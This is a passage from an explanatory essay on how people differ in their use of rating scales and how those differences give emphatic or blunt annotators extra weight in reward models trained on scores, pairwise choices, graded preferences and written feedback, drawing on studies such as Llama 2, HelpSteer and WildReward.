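People may also differ in the standard they judge by. The reference-group effect, which Heine and colleagues described in 2002, occurs when people compare themselves with those around them. A fairly punctual person in a very punctual city may call herself average, while an equally punctual person elsewhere calls herself very reliable. We can add the local standard, m, to the response function:

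s = a·(u − m) + b

A high standard lowers a person's ratings just as a low offset does, but only on the topic that the standard applies to. If everyone judged by their own country's average, differences between national averages would disappear from the ratings.

Vignettes can help detect strict standards, because someone who has them should also rate the imaginary people strictly. In an earlier analysis of the conscientiousness data, Mõttus and colleagues found that samples that rated the vignettes higher did not consistently rate themselves higher. This gave the reference-group effect only modest support, and the researchers now consider response style much more likely to have distorted the national rankings.

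The effect of local standards is harder to interpret for likes and dislikes than for facts. A student's desk is equally tidy whatever her neighbours' desks look like, so a local standard can change only how she describes it. But someone used to excellent ramen may actually enjoy an ordinary bowl less, and correcting for their standard would then remove a real difference in opinion.

### Standardising each person's ratings

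Researchers who have no vignettes often standardise each person's ratings by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. Ana's scores for the three chatbot answers in the first example were 20, 70 and 90. Standardising turns both her scores and Ben's into about −1.4, 0.3 and 1.0, which is right in their case because they felt the same about the answers.

Standardising also turns Erik's and Fay's scores into −1.4, 0.3 and 1.0, although Erik felt only 40 per cent as strongly as Ben, and Fay liked everything more than Ben did. It assumes that everyone's feelings have the same average and spread. Standardised scores can therefore show which answers a person prefers and how the gaps between them compare, but not whether that person has mild opinions or is easy to please.

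A music study shows how easily researchers can misread the result. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026) played 361 listeners in Japan, Argentina and Italy short clips that an AI model had generated from prompts for sweet, sour, bitter and salty music. Listeners rated from 1 to 5 how well each of twelve words, such as "sweet", "sad" and "cold", described each clip.

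The average rating was 2.69 in Japan, 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy. In the raw ratings, the overall effect of country accounted for 6.9% of the variation not explained by other factors (partial η² = .069). When the researchers standardised each listener's ratings, that share fell below 0.1%. They conclude that most of the overall difference between countries came from how people used the scale.

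The fall in partial η² doesn't support this conclusion. Standardising gives every listener an average of zero, so every country also averages zero, whatever caused the original gap. If Japanese listeners had really heard more taste and emotion in the music, the effect would still have vanished. Spanio and colleagues note that the procedure removes differences in level and spread by design.

Other evidence in the study does suggest a difference in scale use. Japanese listeners gave higher ratings to words for both pleasant and unpleasant emotions, which looks more like acquiescence than a different way of hearing the music. They also chose 1 or 5 for only 26 per cent of ratings, compared with 48 per cent in Argentina and 47 per cent in Italy. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because an average near 2 on a scale that starts at 1 usually means many ratings of 1. Argentine and Italian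 listeners may have chosen end points because most of the words didn't seem to fit.

Standardising was more useful for testing whether listeners in different countries linked the same sounds to the same words. These links differed between countries about as much after standardising as before. For example, Italian and Japanese listeners mostly heard rough, dissonant clips as sour, while Argentine listeners mostly heard them as bitter. A difference in slope or offset would not produce this pattern, because it would affect "sour" and "bitter" alike.

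### Tones, dark circles and other yardsticks

Magnitude matching compares people's ratings of what they perceive through one sense with their ratings for another. Taste researchers use it to compare people who find a substance intensely bitter with people who barely taste it. The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk had participants rate the intensity of tastes and the loudness of tones on the same scale. If two people hear a tone as equally loud but one rates it twice as high, the researcher halves that person's taste ratings before comparing them with the other person's.

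Suppose Ben and Erik hear a tone with an intensity of 5 and rate its loudness on a scale that starts at zero. With their usual slopes, Ben rates it 20 and Erik rates it 50. Both rate their favourite chatbot answer 16 points above the neutral point of 50. Dividing those 16 points by each person's tone rating gives 0.8 for Ben and 0.32 for Erik, which correctly shows that Ben's liking is 2.5 times as strong. But Fay would also rate the tone 50 if she were harsh only when marking answers, so this method would treat her the same as Erik. Her tone rating would show her slope but not that her own neutral point is 30.

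This method assumes that people hear equally well and that they describe their opinions as mildly or strongly as they describe sounds. The second assumption is questionable for a reserved person, who may understate an opinion but has little reason to understate how loud a tone is.

Benjamin and colleagues tested something similar with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. They asked 3,358 people in the United States to answer 18 such questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Half were visual, such as how dark a circle or how curved a line was, and the rest were vignettes about memory, access to information, and crime. For each person, they fitted a line relating that person's answers to the average answers, which gave a slope and an offset.

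An estimated 95 per cent of people had slopes between 0.4 and 1.6 times the average. Someone at the top of this range spreads the same differences four times as widely as someone at the bottom. Many participants answered the questions again, typically seven weeks later. About 89 per cent of the variation in slope lasted, but only about 55 per cent of the variation in offset did, so muted expression seems to be a steadier trait than harshness.

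People's style of using the scale carried over only partly from one topic to another. Across a larger set of questions, about three fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all topics. How widely people spread their answers on the visual questions had a correlation of only 0.12 with how widely they spread their ratings of their own well-being, compared with 0.46 for the vignettes. The vignettes may better capture how people rate feelings. But people may also fill in missing details from their own lives, so that their vignette ratings partly reflect their own well-being. The study can't separate these explanations, so it is hard to choose between circles and vignettes.

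To check the correction, Benjamin and colleagues had people rate their height from 0 to 100 and also give it in feet and inches. If the ratings tracked actual height perfectly, the standardised relationship between the two would be 1. The correction raised it from 0.49 to 0.85 for height, and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight. This is the most direct evidence that any of these corrections works. However, part of the improvement comes from allowing for random error in the ratings, and the correction may not work as well for feelings as it does for height.

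Correcting one person's answers is much harder than correcting a group's. Even with 18 questions, the typical error in a person's estimated slope was 0.27. If Ben's true slope is 0.4 but is estimated at 0.13, dividing by the estimate makes his feelings look about three times as strong as they are. Benjamin and colleagues therefore corrected averages and other statistics for the whole sample rather than individual scores.

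The corrections left the links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as income and marriage much the same, but changed several of the links with anxiety. This is because different groups used the scale similarly around 70, near the average for life satisfaction, but differently around 55, near the average for the anxiety question.

The participants all came from one country and one online marketplace for small tasks, so the study can't be used to compare countries. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being"*, Kaiser (2025) called the method a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples.

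### Which differences each method can recover

Whether a method can tell Ben from Erik, or Erik from Fay, depends on what it assumes people have in common.

| Method | Assumed to be the same for everyone | Muted expression or mild opinions (Ben or Erik)? | Harsh marking or low opinions (Fay or Erik)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring vignettes | What the imaginary people feel | Yes | Yes |
| Standardising | Average and spread of feelings | No | No |
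| Magnitude matching | Loudness of the tones | Yes | No |
| Calibration questions | True answers to the questions | Yes, but imprecisely for individuals | Only if the harshness extends to other topics |

Even where the table has a "yes", the order of people's feelings is easier to recover than their relative size. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) found experimentally that people's use of scales departs slightly from a straight line. It then re-examined more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers on well-being, and found that curvature of this size rarely changed whether something appeared to raise or lower well-being, but made the relative sizes of effects unreliable. If two people's feelings are comparable at all, we may therefore be able to learn that Ben liked an answer more than Erik did, but saying he liked it "2.5 times as much" would be too precise.

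None of these methods can detect tact towards a particular person. Ann speaks kindly about her friend's poem to spare his feelings, but she would rate a grey circle or an imaginary reader plainly, so the correction would not adjust what she said about the poem. To find out what she really thought, we would have to ask her when her friend couldn't hear, or see whether she reads the poem again.

Vignettes could in principle work with words as well as numbers. Ben could describe in his own words how satisfied each imaginary reader was. If he wrote that the woman whose problem the chatbot had solved was "fairly pleased", we would have good reason to read his "not bad" as praise.

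## How much does each annotator count in a reward model trained on choices or scores?

How much an annotator counts depends on the kind of feedback developers collect and the formula they use to turn it into rewards. Suppose 100 annotators judge two chatbot answers, X and Y. Forty emphatic annotators, with a slope of 2, prefer X, and sixty reserved annotators, with a slope of 1, prefer Y. Everyone feels the same one-unit difference between the answers, so neither group cares more. If a developer could observe these feelings and average them, Y would lead by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

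### Averaging scores

Developers can fit a reward model to scores by minimising the squared error, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the scores and the model's predictions. For any one output, the number that minimises this sum is the average score:

r = average of (a·u + b)

Suppose every annotator has an offset of 3, and feels 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for the other.

| | Score for X | Score for Y |
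|---|---|---|
| Emphatic group (40 people) | 5 | 3 |
| Reserved group (60 people) | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 |

X's reward is 0.2 higher than Y's, although the average feeling favours Y by 0.2. The difference between the two rewards is the average of a·(u_X − u_Y), so an annotator's influence is proportional to the slope a. Each emphatic annotator counts as much as two reserved ones, so the emphatic group's preference would prevail if the group made up more than a third of the annotators.

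Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that fitting a reward model to scores by squared error recovers people's average utility (how much they value each output), even without data on who gave which score. They count this as an advantage of scores over choices. But the proof assumes that scores equal utilities. If some people's scores change more than others' for the same difference in utility, the method recovers the average score, which gives those people extra weight.

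Offsets are harmless here because every annotator scored both answers, so each person's b shifts X and Y equally. They matter when different people score different answers. Suppose Ana, whose offset is 50, scores one answer, and Carla, whose offset is 40, scores another. Both have a slope of 10, and both would value the first answer at 2 and the second at 2.5. Ana gives the first answer 70 and Carla gives the second 65, so the worse answer gets the higher reward.

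Assigning annotators at random reduces this problem but requires many scores per answer. If offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points and three people score each answer, differences in offset alone typically shift the gap between two averages by about 8 points. With 100 people per answer, the shift is about 1.4 points. Random assignment doesn't help with differences in slope, because an emphatic annotator still has more influence on whichever answers they score.

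Harsh raters do less damage if they score every output for a given prompt. Further training compares possible outputs for the same prompt, so lowering all of their rewards equally changes nothing. The danger is greater if, for example, a developer adds a new chatbot's answers to old prompts and a new, harsher group scores those answers.

### Choosing between two outputs

When annotators choose between two outputs, the offset drops out, because adding the same number to both sides of a comparison cannot change which is larger. In the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator's slope then multiplies the felt difference:

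P(X chosen over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−a·(u_X − u_Y))

With a felt difference of one unit, an emphatic annotator chooses X 88 per cent of the time, and a reserved annotator chooses Y 73 per cent of the time. Pooling their choices gives X a share of

0.4 × 0.881 + 0.6 × 0.269 = 0.514

The reserved annotators are the majority, but they so often choose the answer they like less that X wins narrowly. If nobody made such errors, Y would win 60 votes to 40.

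An annotator with a high slope therefore chooses more consistently, but consistency can bring only limited influence. In the table, influence on choices is the probability of choosing the preferred answer minus the probability of choosing the other, again for a felt difference of one unit.

| Slope | Influence on average scores | Influence on choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
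| 2 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

In a reward model trained on choices, no annotator can count for more than one vote, however emphatic they are. An annotator's influence rises by about 65 per cent when their slope goes from 1 to 2, but by only about 4 per cent when it goes from 4 to 10.

The winner can also change with the size of the difference annotators feel between the answers. If everyone in the example felt a difference of three units, even the reserved annotators would choose their preferred answer 95 per cent of the time, and Y would win with 57 per cent of the choices. Pooled choices are therefore similar to pooled scores when the answers are close in quality, and to a simple vote when they are far apart.

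These calculations assume that someone with a low slope in scores also chooses inconsistently, but Ben can call his favourite answer "not bad" and still choose it every time. Reserved people lose influence in choice data only if they also choose inconsistently, and that depends on where the errors arise. If Ben forms a clear opinion but wavers over how to report it, a low slope makes his reported differences small, so the wavering can more easily reverse his choice. If the errors arise earlier, while he is forming the opinion, his slope multiplies the errors as well as the feelings and cancels out when he compares answers.

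People making choices can also show something like an offset by favouring one position. In *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates*, one person tried thousands of times to click on the redder of two coloured boxes, and chose the left-hand box about 60 per cent of the time, although each box was the redder one equally often. Showing outputs in random order stops this habit from favouring any particular output. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the average preference between the first and second output was almost exactly zero.

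Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, as *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes. This exaggerates small leads. With many annotators per pair, if 51.4 per cent choose X, the training data record only that X is better and leave out the votes of the 48.6 per cent who chose Y.

### Strong preference or steady choosing?

An annotator's choices alone are not enough to tell whether they have a strong preference or are just consistent. Someone who chooses X over Y 88 per cent of the time might have a slope (a) of 2 and feel a difference (u_X − u_Y) of one unit, or have a slope of 1 and feel a difference of two. Only the product, a·(u_X − u_Y), affects the probability, so more choices of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases.

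This problem is well known in discrete-choice modelling, the statistical study of how people choose between options such as products or travel routes. The marketing researchers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere drew attention to it in 1993. If price has a larger coefficient in one group of shoppers than in another, the first group may care more about price, or may make fewer random choices. The experiment with coloured boxes illustrates the second possibility. In one set of 6,100 trials, the person chose wrongly 9 per cent of the time, with fewer errors when the colours differed more. Someone with poorer colour vision would have made more errors, and a choice model fitted to their choices would have given redness a smaller coefficient, as if it mattered less to them.

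More elaborate statistical models do not separate how consistently people choose from how strong their preferences are, because the data determine only the product of the two. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* used ten datasets to fit models that allowed some people to choose more randomly than others. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose argue that such models fit better only because they allow more flexible distributions of preferences.

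A model can separate an annotator's scale from the reward if it makes additional assumptions. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that all annotators share one reward function but differ in a scale that multiplies it. They also have to fix part of the scale in advance, because otherwise the two could not be separated. They interpret the scale as an annotator's rationality or expertise. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, likewise calls the multiplier in the choice formula a rationality parameter.

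People with a low multiplier may just not mind much which output wins, though that name suggests they make mistakes. Dong and colleagues cite research showing that people answer less consistently when they lack strong attitudes, and note that consistency may also fall when two outputs barely differ. Consistency is therefore some evidence of strong feeling, but not proof. For example, an annotator who always picks the longer answer to finish quickly is perfectly consistent, so their choices get full weight.

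### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Asking annotators how much better one output is than the other recovers some of the information that a plain choice discards, but it also brings back the differences in slope between annotators.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of chatbots, describes a reward model trained on more than a million comparisons. Annotators graded their preferences from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta then added a margin, m, to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

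loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The loss shrinks as the chosen output's reward rises above the rejected one's. If a margin of 2 is added, the gap between the rewards must be 2 larger for the loss to be as small as before. Larger margins for stronger preferences therefore teach the model to give those outputs rewards that are further apart.

Suppose the emphatic annotators in the example say that X is "better", with a margin of 2, and the reserved ones say that Y is "slightly better", with a margin of 1. Nobody makes errors. Minimising the total loss still puts Y's reward above X's, by 0.52. The lead would have been 0.73 if the emphatic group had also said "slightly better".

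This loss limits the effect of emphasis. When the two rewards are equal, the pull of a comparison on them is σ(m), which is 0.5 with no margin and can never exceed 1. The most emphatic annotator therefore pulls at most twice as hard as one whose margin is zero, and a group smaller than a third of the annotators cannot outweigh the rest through emphasis. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) multiplies the margin by an additional factor, α. Developers might choose α to make the model more accurate, but it also determines how much extra weight emphatic annotators get.

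The grades do track real differences between pairs. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 81 per cent of the pairs they had graded "significantly better", but on only 55 per cent of those graded "negligibly better / unsure". Annotators also agreed with each other more often when the outputs were more distinct. However, these results don't show that one annotator's "significantly better" means the same as another's.

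Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less as the amount of data grew. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) introduced a "scaled" Bradley–Terry loss, which multiplies the loss for each comparison by its grade: 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This is equivalent to counting the comparison once, twice or three times. In the example, the emphatic group now has 40 × 2 = 80 votes and the reserved group has 60 × 1 = 60, so X wins.

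The scaled loss scored 92.7 per cent on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model gives the better of two outputs a higher reward. The plain loss and the loss with a margin both scored 91.5. The gain is small, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* later criticised the benchmark for artefacts that could favour some models. RewardBench also has only one right answer per question, so it cannot show whether the model gives different annotators a fair share of influence.

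Counting a vote twice is also different from recording a difference twice as large. If everyone agrees that X is slightly better, the scaled loss keeps falling as the gap between the rewards widens, as it would if everyone said "much better". The lower grade only weakens the training's push to widen the gap. A rating of zero has no effect when the rating multiplies the reward difference inside the loss. *Tournesol* (2021), which describes a platform where volunteers compare videos on a continuous scale, notes that such a rating is equivalent to not contributing. Yet someone who rates two videos equal has given information about both.

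The 2025 survey also describes a method that uses a probability as the target. If "better" stands for an 88 per cent chance of being chosen and "slightly better" for 73 per cent, X's share in the example is 51.4 per cent, the same as for choices with errors. Mild agreement then produces a small difference in reward. But the developer has to decide which probability each phrase stands for, and applies the same figures to reserved and emphatic people.

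The table shows how large the emphatic group has to be before X wins. If the group is larger than that but under 50 per cent, a minority wins by being more emphatic or consistent, although everyone feels equally strongly.

| Feedback and formula | Share the emphatic group needs |
|---|---|
| Scores, squared error | 33% |
| Graded preferences, scaled loss | 33% |
| Choices with errors | 38% |
| Graded preferences, loss with margins of 2 and 1 | 45% |
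| Choices without errors | 50% |

### Graded preferences in recent datasets

*HelpSteer3-Preference*, from 2025, combines the scaled loss with strict rules for conflicting annotations. Annotators rated each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. The researchers kept the three annotations that agreed most closely and discarded the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. Otherwise they averaged the three, rounded to a whole number, and did not train on the pair if the result was zero.

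Under these rules, no pair is used for training if the three remaining annotators disagree about which output is better. Opposing grades are close enough to be kept only if both are "slightly better", and any mixture of three such grades rounds to zero. Suppose two emphatic annotators say X is "better" and three reserved ones say Y is "slightly better". The reserved annotators agree most closely, so their view becomes the label, and the emphatic minority has no influence on that pair.

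Emphasis still affects how much one pair counts relative to another. The annotators for general, scientific and coding questions most often said "better", while those for questions in other languages than English gave more hedged judgments. The researchers suggest two explanations. The annotators worked for different companies, one of which might have trained its staff, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgments. Alternatively, the questions in other languages may have been easier, so the outputs differed less. This is the same problem as telling Ben from Erik, but for a whole dataset. The scaled loss gives the multilingual annotators too little weight if the first explanation is right, whereas under the second their lower weight reflects the smaller differences they saw.

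The weight matters because answer length affected reward models trained on the two sets of judgments differently. When the researchers made the worse answer longer, the English model scored the better answer higher only 59.8 per cent of the time, down from 84.6 per cent, while the multilingual model fell only from 84.7 to 78.3 per cent. In a model trained on both sets, the more strongly worded English judgments would have extra influence over how much length matters. The number of judgments probably matters more than the wording, though, since there were about four times as many English pairs.

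Plain choices remain common. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is because they are simple and fit naturally with statistical models of choice.

### Ranking many outputs: the Borda count

With more than two outputs, a reward model has to combine many comparisons into one ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An output's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another output:

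BC(A) = average over the outputs B of P(A chosen over B)

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give any output any reward, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. It holds because, at the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each output equals the number it had; otherwise, raising or lowering its reward would improve the fit. The model also predicts more wins for outputs with higher rewards, so the outputs with the highest rewards must be those that won most often.

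Suppose the example also has a third answer, Z, and nobody makes errors. The emphatic group ranks the answers X, Z, Y, and the reserved group ranks them Y, X, Z.

| | Chosen over X | Chosen over Y | Chosen over Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Y | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Z | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

X now has the highest reward, although 60 of the 100 annotators still prefer Y to X. X wins because everyone prefers it to Z, while the emphatic group puts Y last. If the developer had never generated Z, Y would have won.

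Slopes played no part in this result. When annotators make no errors, each one contributes to an output's Borda count only the share of other outputs that they like less than that one. Stretching or shifting someone's feelings does not change that share, so Ana, Ben, Erik and Fay would all have the same influence. The number of outputs that someone ranks between X and Y is a crude measure of how far apart X and Y are for that person, but it depends on which outputs the developer includes.

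The choice of which outputs to include can have a surprisingly large effect. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on choices without a separate reward model. In one of the paper's examples, two equally large groups disagree about three responses. Raising the third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2 to 4 per cent changes which of the other two ranks first.

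They also varied how random people's choices were. When the three responses were equally common, the method favoured a response with an average reward of 4.5 over one with an average of 5. Making everyone's choices more random reversed this, so less reliable annotators produced the better result. The limit on influence explains this. When people almost always choose the response they prefer, their choices no longer show which preferences are strong, and errors restore some of that information.

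Borda's rule can also favour outputs that nobody likes very much. Shirali and colleagues imagine one group that strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large group that strongly prefers short ones, and a third that slightly prefers medium ones. The average reward is highest for the long and short summaries, but the medium ones have the highest Borda count, even though annotators choose them over each alternative only 50.3 per cent of the time.

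Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider buying an electric car. When they treated the four possible answers as competing outputs, Borda's rule ranked first an answer that was only the second or third choice of each political group, while the average reward favoured a different answer. However, the researchers had to estimate each group's rewards from the distribution of its members' answers, so they inferred strength of preference from agreement within the group. A group whose members all leaned slightly the same way would appear to have a strong preference.

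Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda's rule ranks outputs the same way as the average does if people's departures from the average opinion are independent and follow the same pattern for every output, as they might if they came from ordinary carelessness. If the departures depend on the output, for instance because one group cares a lot about a particular kind of answer, the two rankings can differ, even when most people prefer the output with the higher average in every pair.

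### Rewarding emphasis or ignoring intensity

In the original example, everyone felt equally strongly, so a vote without errors gave the same winner as the average feeling, while pooled scores did not. Now suppose all 100 annotators have a slope of 1, and the forty who prefer X feel a difference of two units while the other sixty feel a difference of one. The scores, choices and graded preferences would be the same as before. But the average feeling now favours X by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so pooled scores give the same winner as the average feeling and the vote does not.

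Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic case in which a vote goes wrong. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, and asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for students from low-income families. Most users come from wealthier families and prefer other content. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent lose 1 unit from seeing the information and 20 per cent gain 10. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, yet the information loses the vote by 80 to 20. It would win on scores if the poorer students expressed their gains as strongly as the others expressed their losses, but it would lose if the poorer students had a tenth of the others' slope.

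Scores also make it easy to gain influence by exaggerating. Anyone who realises that the developer averages scores can give their favourite answer the maximum and the rest the minimum. Choices limit what one person can gain this way, but under Borda's rule a voter can still help a favourite by ranking its closest rival below outputs they like less. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences. They also point out that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so giving more weight to intensity is not always an improvement.

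Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous choices, even with unlimited data. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) therefore also measure how long people take to choose. Scores also measure intensity, but on each annotator's own scale.

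## What happens to hedged remarks when written feedback is turned into a reward?

A developer can average Ben's scores or count his choices directly, but must first turn his "not bad" into a number or a training example. The three main ways to do this are to have a program score the sentiment of the words, have a language model grade the user's reaction to an answer, or have a chatbot use a written complaint to produce a better answer. Mild wording causes different problems in each case.

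### Scoring the sentiment of a remark

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system that learns a reward from the sentiment of written feedback. Teachers could write whatever they liked, whereas most earlier systems expected a particular kind of input, such as commands.

The setting was a two-player game in which a learner steered a robot around a field of coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see the shapes' values. After each eight-second round, the teacher sent the learner chat messages.

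The system takes the learner's place and processes each message in three steps. A standard program, VADER, gives the wording a sentiment score between −1 and 1, which the system multiplies by 30. The system then works out what the message is about. "Good job" concerns everything the robot has just collected, while "the light-blue squares are high valued" concerns one kind of object. Finally, a regression looks for the rewards that best explain the sentiment:

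sentiment score = f₁·w₁ + f₂·w₂ + … + random error

Here w is the reward for each kind of object and f is the share of the message that concerns it. If "good job" scores 12 after the robot has collected three pink squares and one blue square, then 0.75·w_pink + 0.25·w_blue should be about 12. Further messages help to separate the two rewards, and the system treats the resulting values of w as the teacher's preferences.

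How a hedged remark is rewarded depends on its sentiment score, which only roughly matches what people mean. "Not a good move" scored −10 and "I think Yellow is bad" scored −16, although people take "not good" to mean almost the same as "bad". The "I think" evidently did little to soften the second remark, which is reasonable because it hedges only the writer's certainty.

### The same preferences in blunt and understated words

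Suppose Ana and Ben both teach the system, and both value a pink square at 8 and a yellow one at −5. Each makes one remark about each colour. Ana's remarks get sentiment scores of twice the true values, while Ben's get 0.8 times the true values (both multipliers are invented).

The system uses a prior with a mean of zero and a variance of 25 for every reward, and a variance of 0.5 for the random error. After one remark about a single kind of object, its estimate of the reward is therefore 25/(25 + 0.5), or 98 per cent, of the sentiment score.

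| | True value | Ana's sentiment score | Estimate from Ana | Ben's sentiment score | Estimate from Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink square | 8 | 16 | 15.7 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Yellow square | −5 | −10 | −9.8 | −4 | −3.9 |

Ben's coefficients are 40 per cent the size of Ana's. More remarks of the same kind wouldn't help, since they would only bring the estimate for pink closer to 6.4.

If Ben is the only teacher, the system still ranks pink above yellow, but his robot would waste more time on other objects than Ana's would. This is because the system draws a random value for each reward from the range it considers plausible, and acts on those values instead of always picking the object with the highest estimate. A kind of object that nobody has mentioned would beat pink about 11 per cent of the time after Ben's remark, compared with 0.1 per cent after Ana's.

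The effect is worse if a developer pools remarks from people who disagree, because blunt teachers then outweigh understated ones, just as emphatic annotators do when a reward model averages scores. Sumers and colleagues avoided this problem in their live experiment by giving each learner one teacher.

### Allowing for what people leave unsaid

Sumers and colleagues call the system described so far the "literal" learner. They also built a "pragmatic" learner with two extra rules. If a message has no detectable sentiment, the pragmatic learner gives it a score of +15, because teachers often just wrote "pink circles" when they meant that pink circles were good. It also lowers its estimate for anything the message doesn't mention.

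The researchers recorded 104 pairs of people playing ten rounds each. They then recruited another 148 people to teach the artificial learners live. A third artificial learner was a neural network trained on the recorded games to predict the teachers' rewards directly from their words and the robot's behaviour. The table shows the average score as a percentage of the highest possible score.

| Learner | Score |
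|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner beat the literal one by about 8 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 12.9. It came close to the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. Allowing for what people leave unsaid can help, but the experiment changed both rules at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

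These rules don't solve Ben's problem. His hedged praise of pink squares scores 6.4, so he would have more influence if he wrote only "pink squares", which automatically scores +15. A weary "yellow squares again" would also count as praise if the program found no sentiment in it. The rule works in this game because teachers mostly name things they want. It would work poorly for users who mention a fault without calling it one.

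The neural network could learn that certain muted phrases usually express strong preferences, because its training data include the true rewards. But it would learn what a phrase means on average, and Sumers and colleagues suspect that individual teachers' styles interfered with its learning. Nobody has the true rewards of real chatbot users to train on.

### Grading the user's next message

A language model can judge whether a user's next message suggests that the previous answer was good, instead of counting positive and negative words. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a reward model on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82 per cent gave no explicit feedback, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent were positive.

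Their grader sorts messages into explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction, and defaults to neutral ambiguity without strong evidence. The researchers kept about 12,000 neutral cases in which the same user had given positive feedback on a similar topic within two turns, and discarded the rest. Neutral messages from people who occasionally praise the chatbot can therefore be kept, but those from people who never praise it are discarded.

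The four remaining categories become scores from 1 to 4. Suppose Ana rejects answers she dislikes (1) and thanks the chatbot for those she likes (4), while Ben corrects errors (2) and otherwise carries on with a related question (3). Ana's scores then differ by three points and Ben's by only one. Peng and colleagues chose a training method that doesn't assume equal gaps between the categories, but the resulting reward is the expected score on the 1-to-4 scale, so Ana's likes and dislikes still move it three times as far as Ben's.

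The method is attractive because the larger of its two reward models, with 8 billion parameters, matched or beat conventional ones on several benchmarks, and data from more users produced better models. But a few misread reactions can matter a lot. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and the researchers corrected 572 such cases in a dataset of about 186,000. Without this correction, the smaller model's accuracy at recognising justified refusals fell from 90.4 to 28.5 per cent. If a grader consistently misread one group's way of complaining, a small number of errors could similarly distort the reward model's judgement of whatever that group mostly complained about.

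*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) also used a language model to grade satisfaction, and treated thanks in the next message as a sign that the previous answer was satisfactory, although people also thank others for attempts that fail. Manual reviews agreed with the model's grades in over 87 per cent of cases.

### When politeness looks like success

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) used 127 runs, lasting up to a year, to study what happens when small language models keep learning from such reactions. Most runs used a model with 0.6 billion parameters in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model attempted 30 shopping requests a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts the model would train on that night, so the judge's verdict served as a crude reward. Regular exams on 50 unseen requests scored the model from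 0 to 100.

When the judge knew the true outcome, the score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. The score averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14 when the model judged its own attempts. It also declined when the model could see the user's words as well, and five such runs averaged 5 at the end of a year.

Kongsilp therefore trained a separate model to grade the user's reaction without seeing the result. The model went through three versions, which we call the early, lenient and strict graders. The table shows how they treat four reactions. The entries for the lenient and strict graders are based mostly on the guides used to label their training data.

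| User's reaction | Early grader | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perfect, exactly what I needed" | Full weight | Full weight | Full weight |
| "Ok, that works" | Full weight | Half weight | Half weight |
| "I guess that'll do" | Full weight | Ignored | Ignored |
| Warm thanks for trying, then leaving | Full weight | Often accepted | Ignored |

The early grader was trained mostly on Peng and colleagues' labels, which contain few difficult cases such as sarcasm or polite disappointment. It classed "I guess that'll do" as full praise with more than 90 per cent confidence. It still worked fairly well with simulated users who reacted plainly, and its five runs averaged about 40 after two weeks.

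For the lenient grader, Kongsilp made the simulated users more realistic by having them also give vague replies, move on without comment or give up politely. Two of the five runs did nearly as well as those with a perfect judge, reaching 55 and 57 by day 14. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered.

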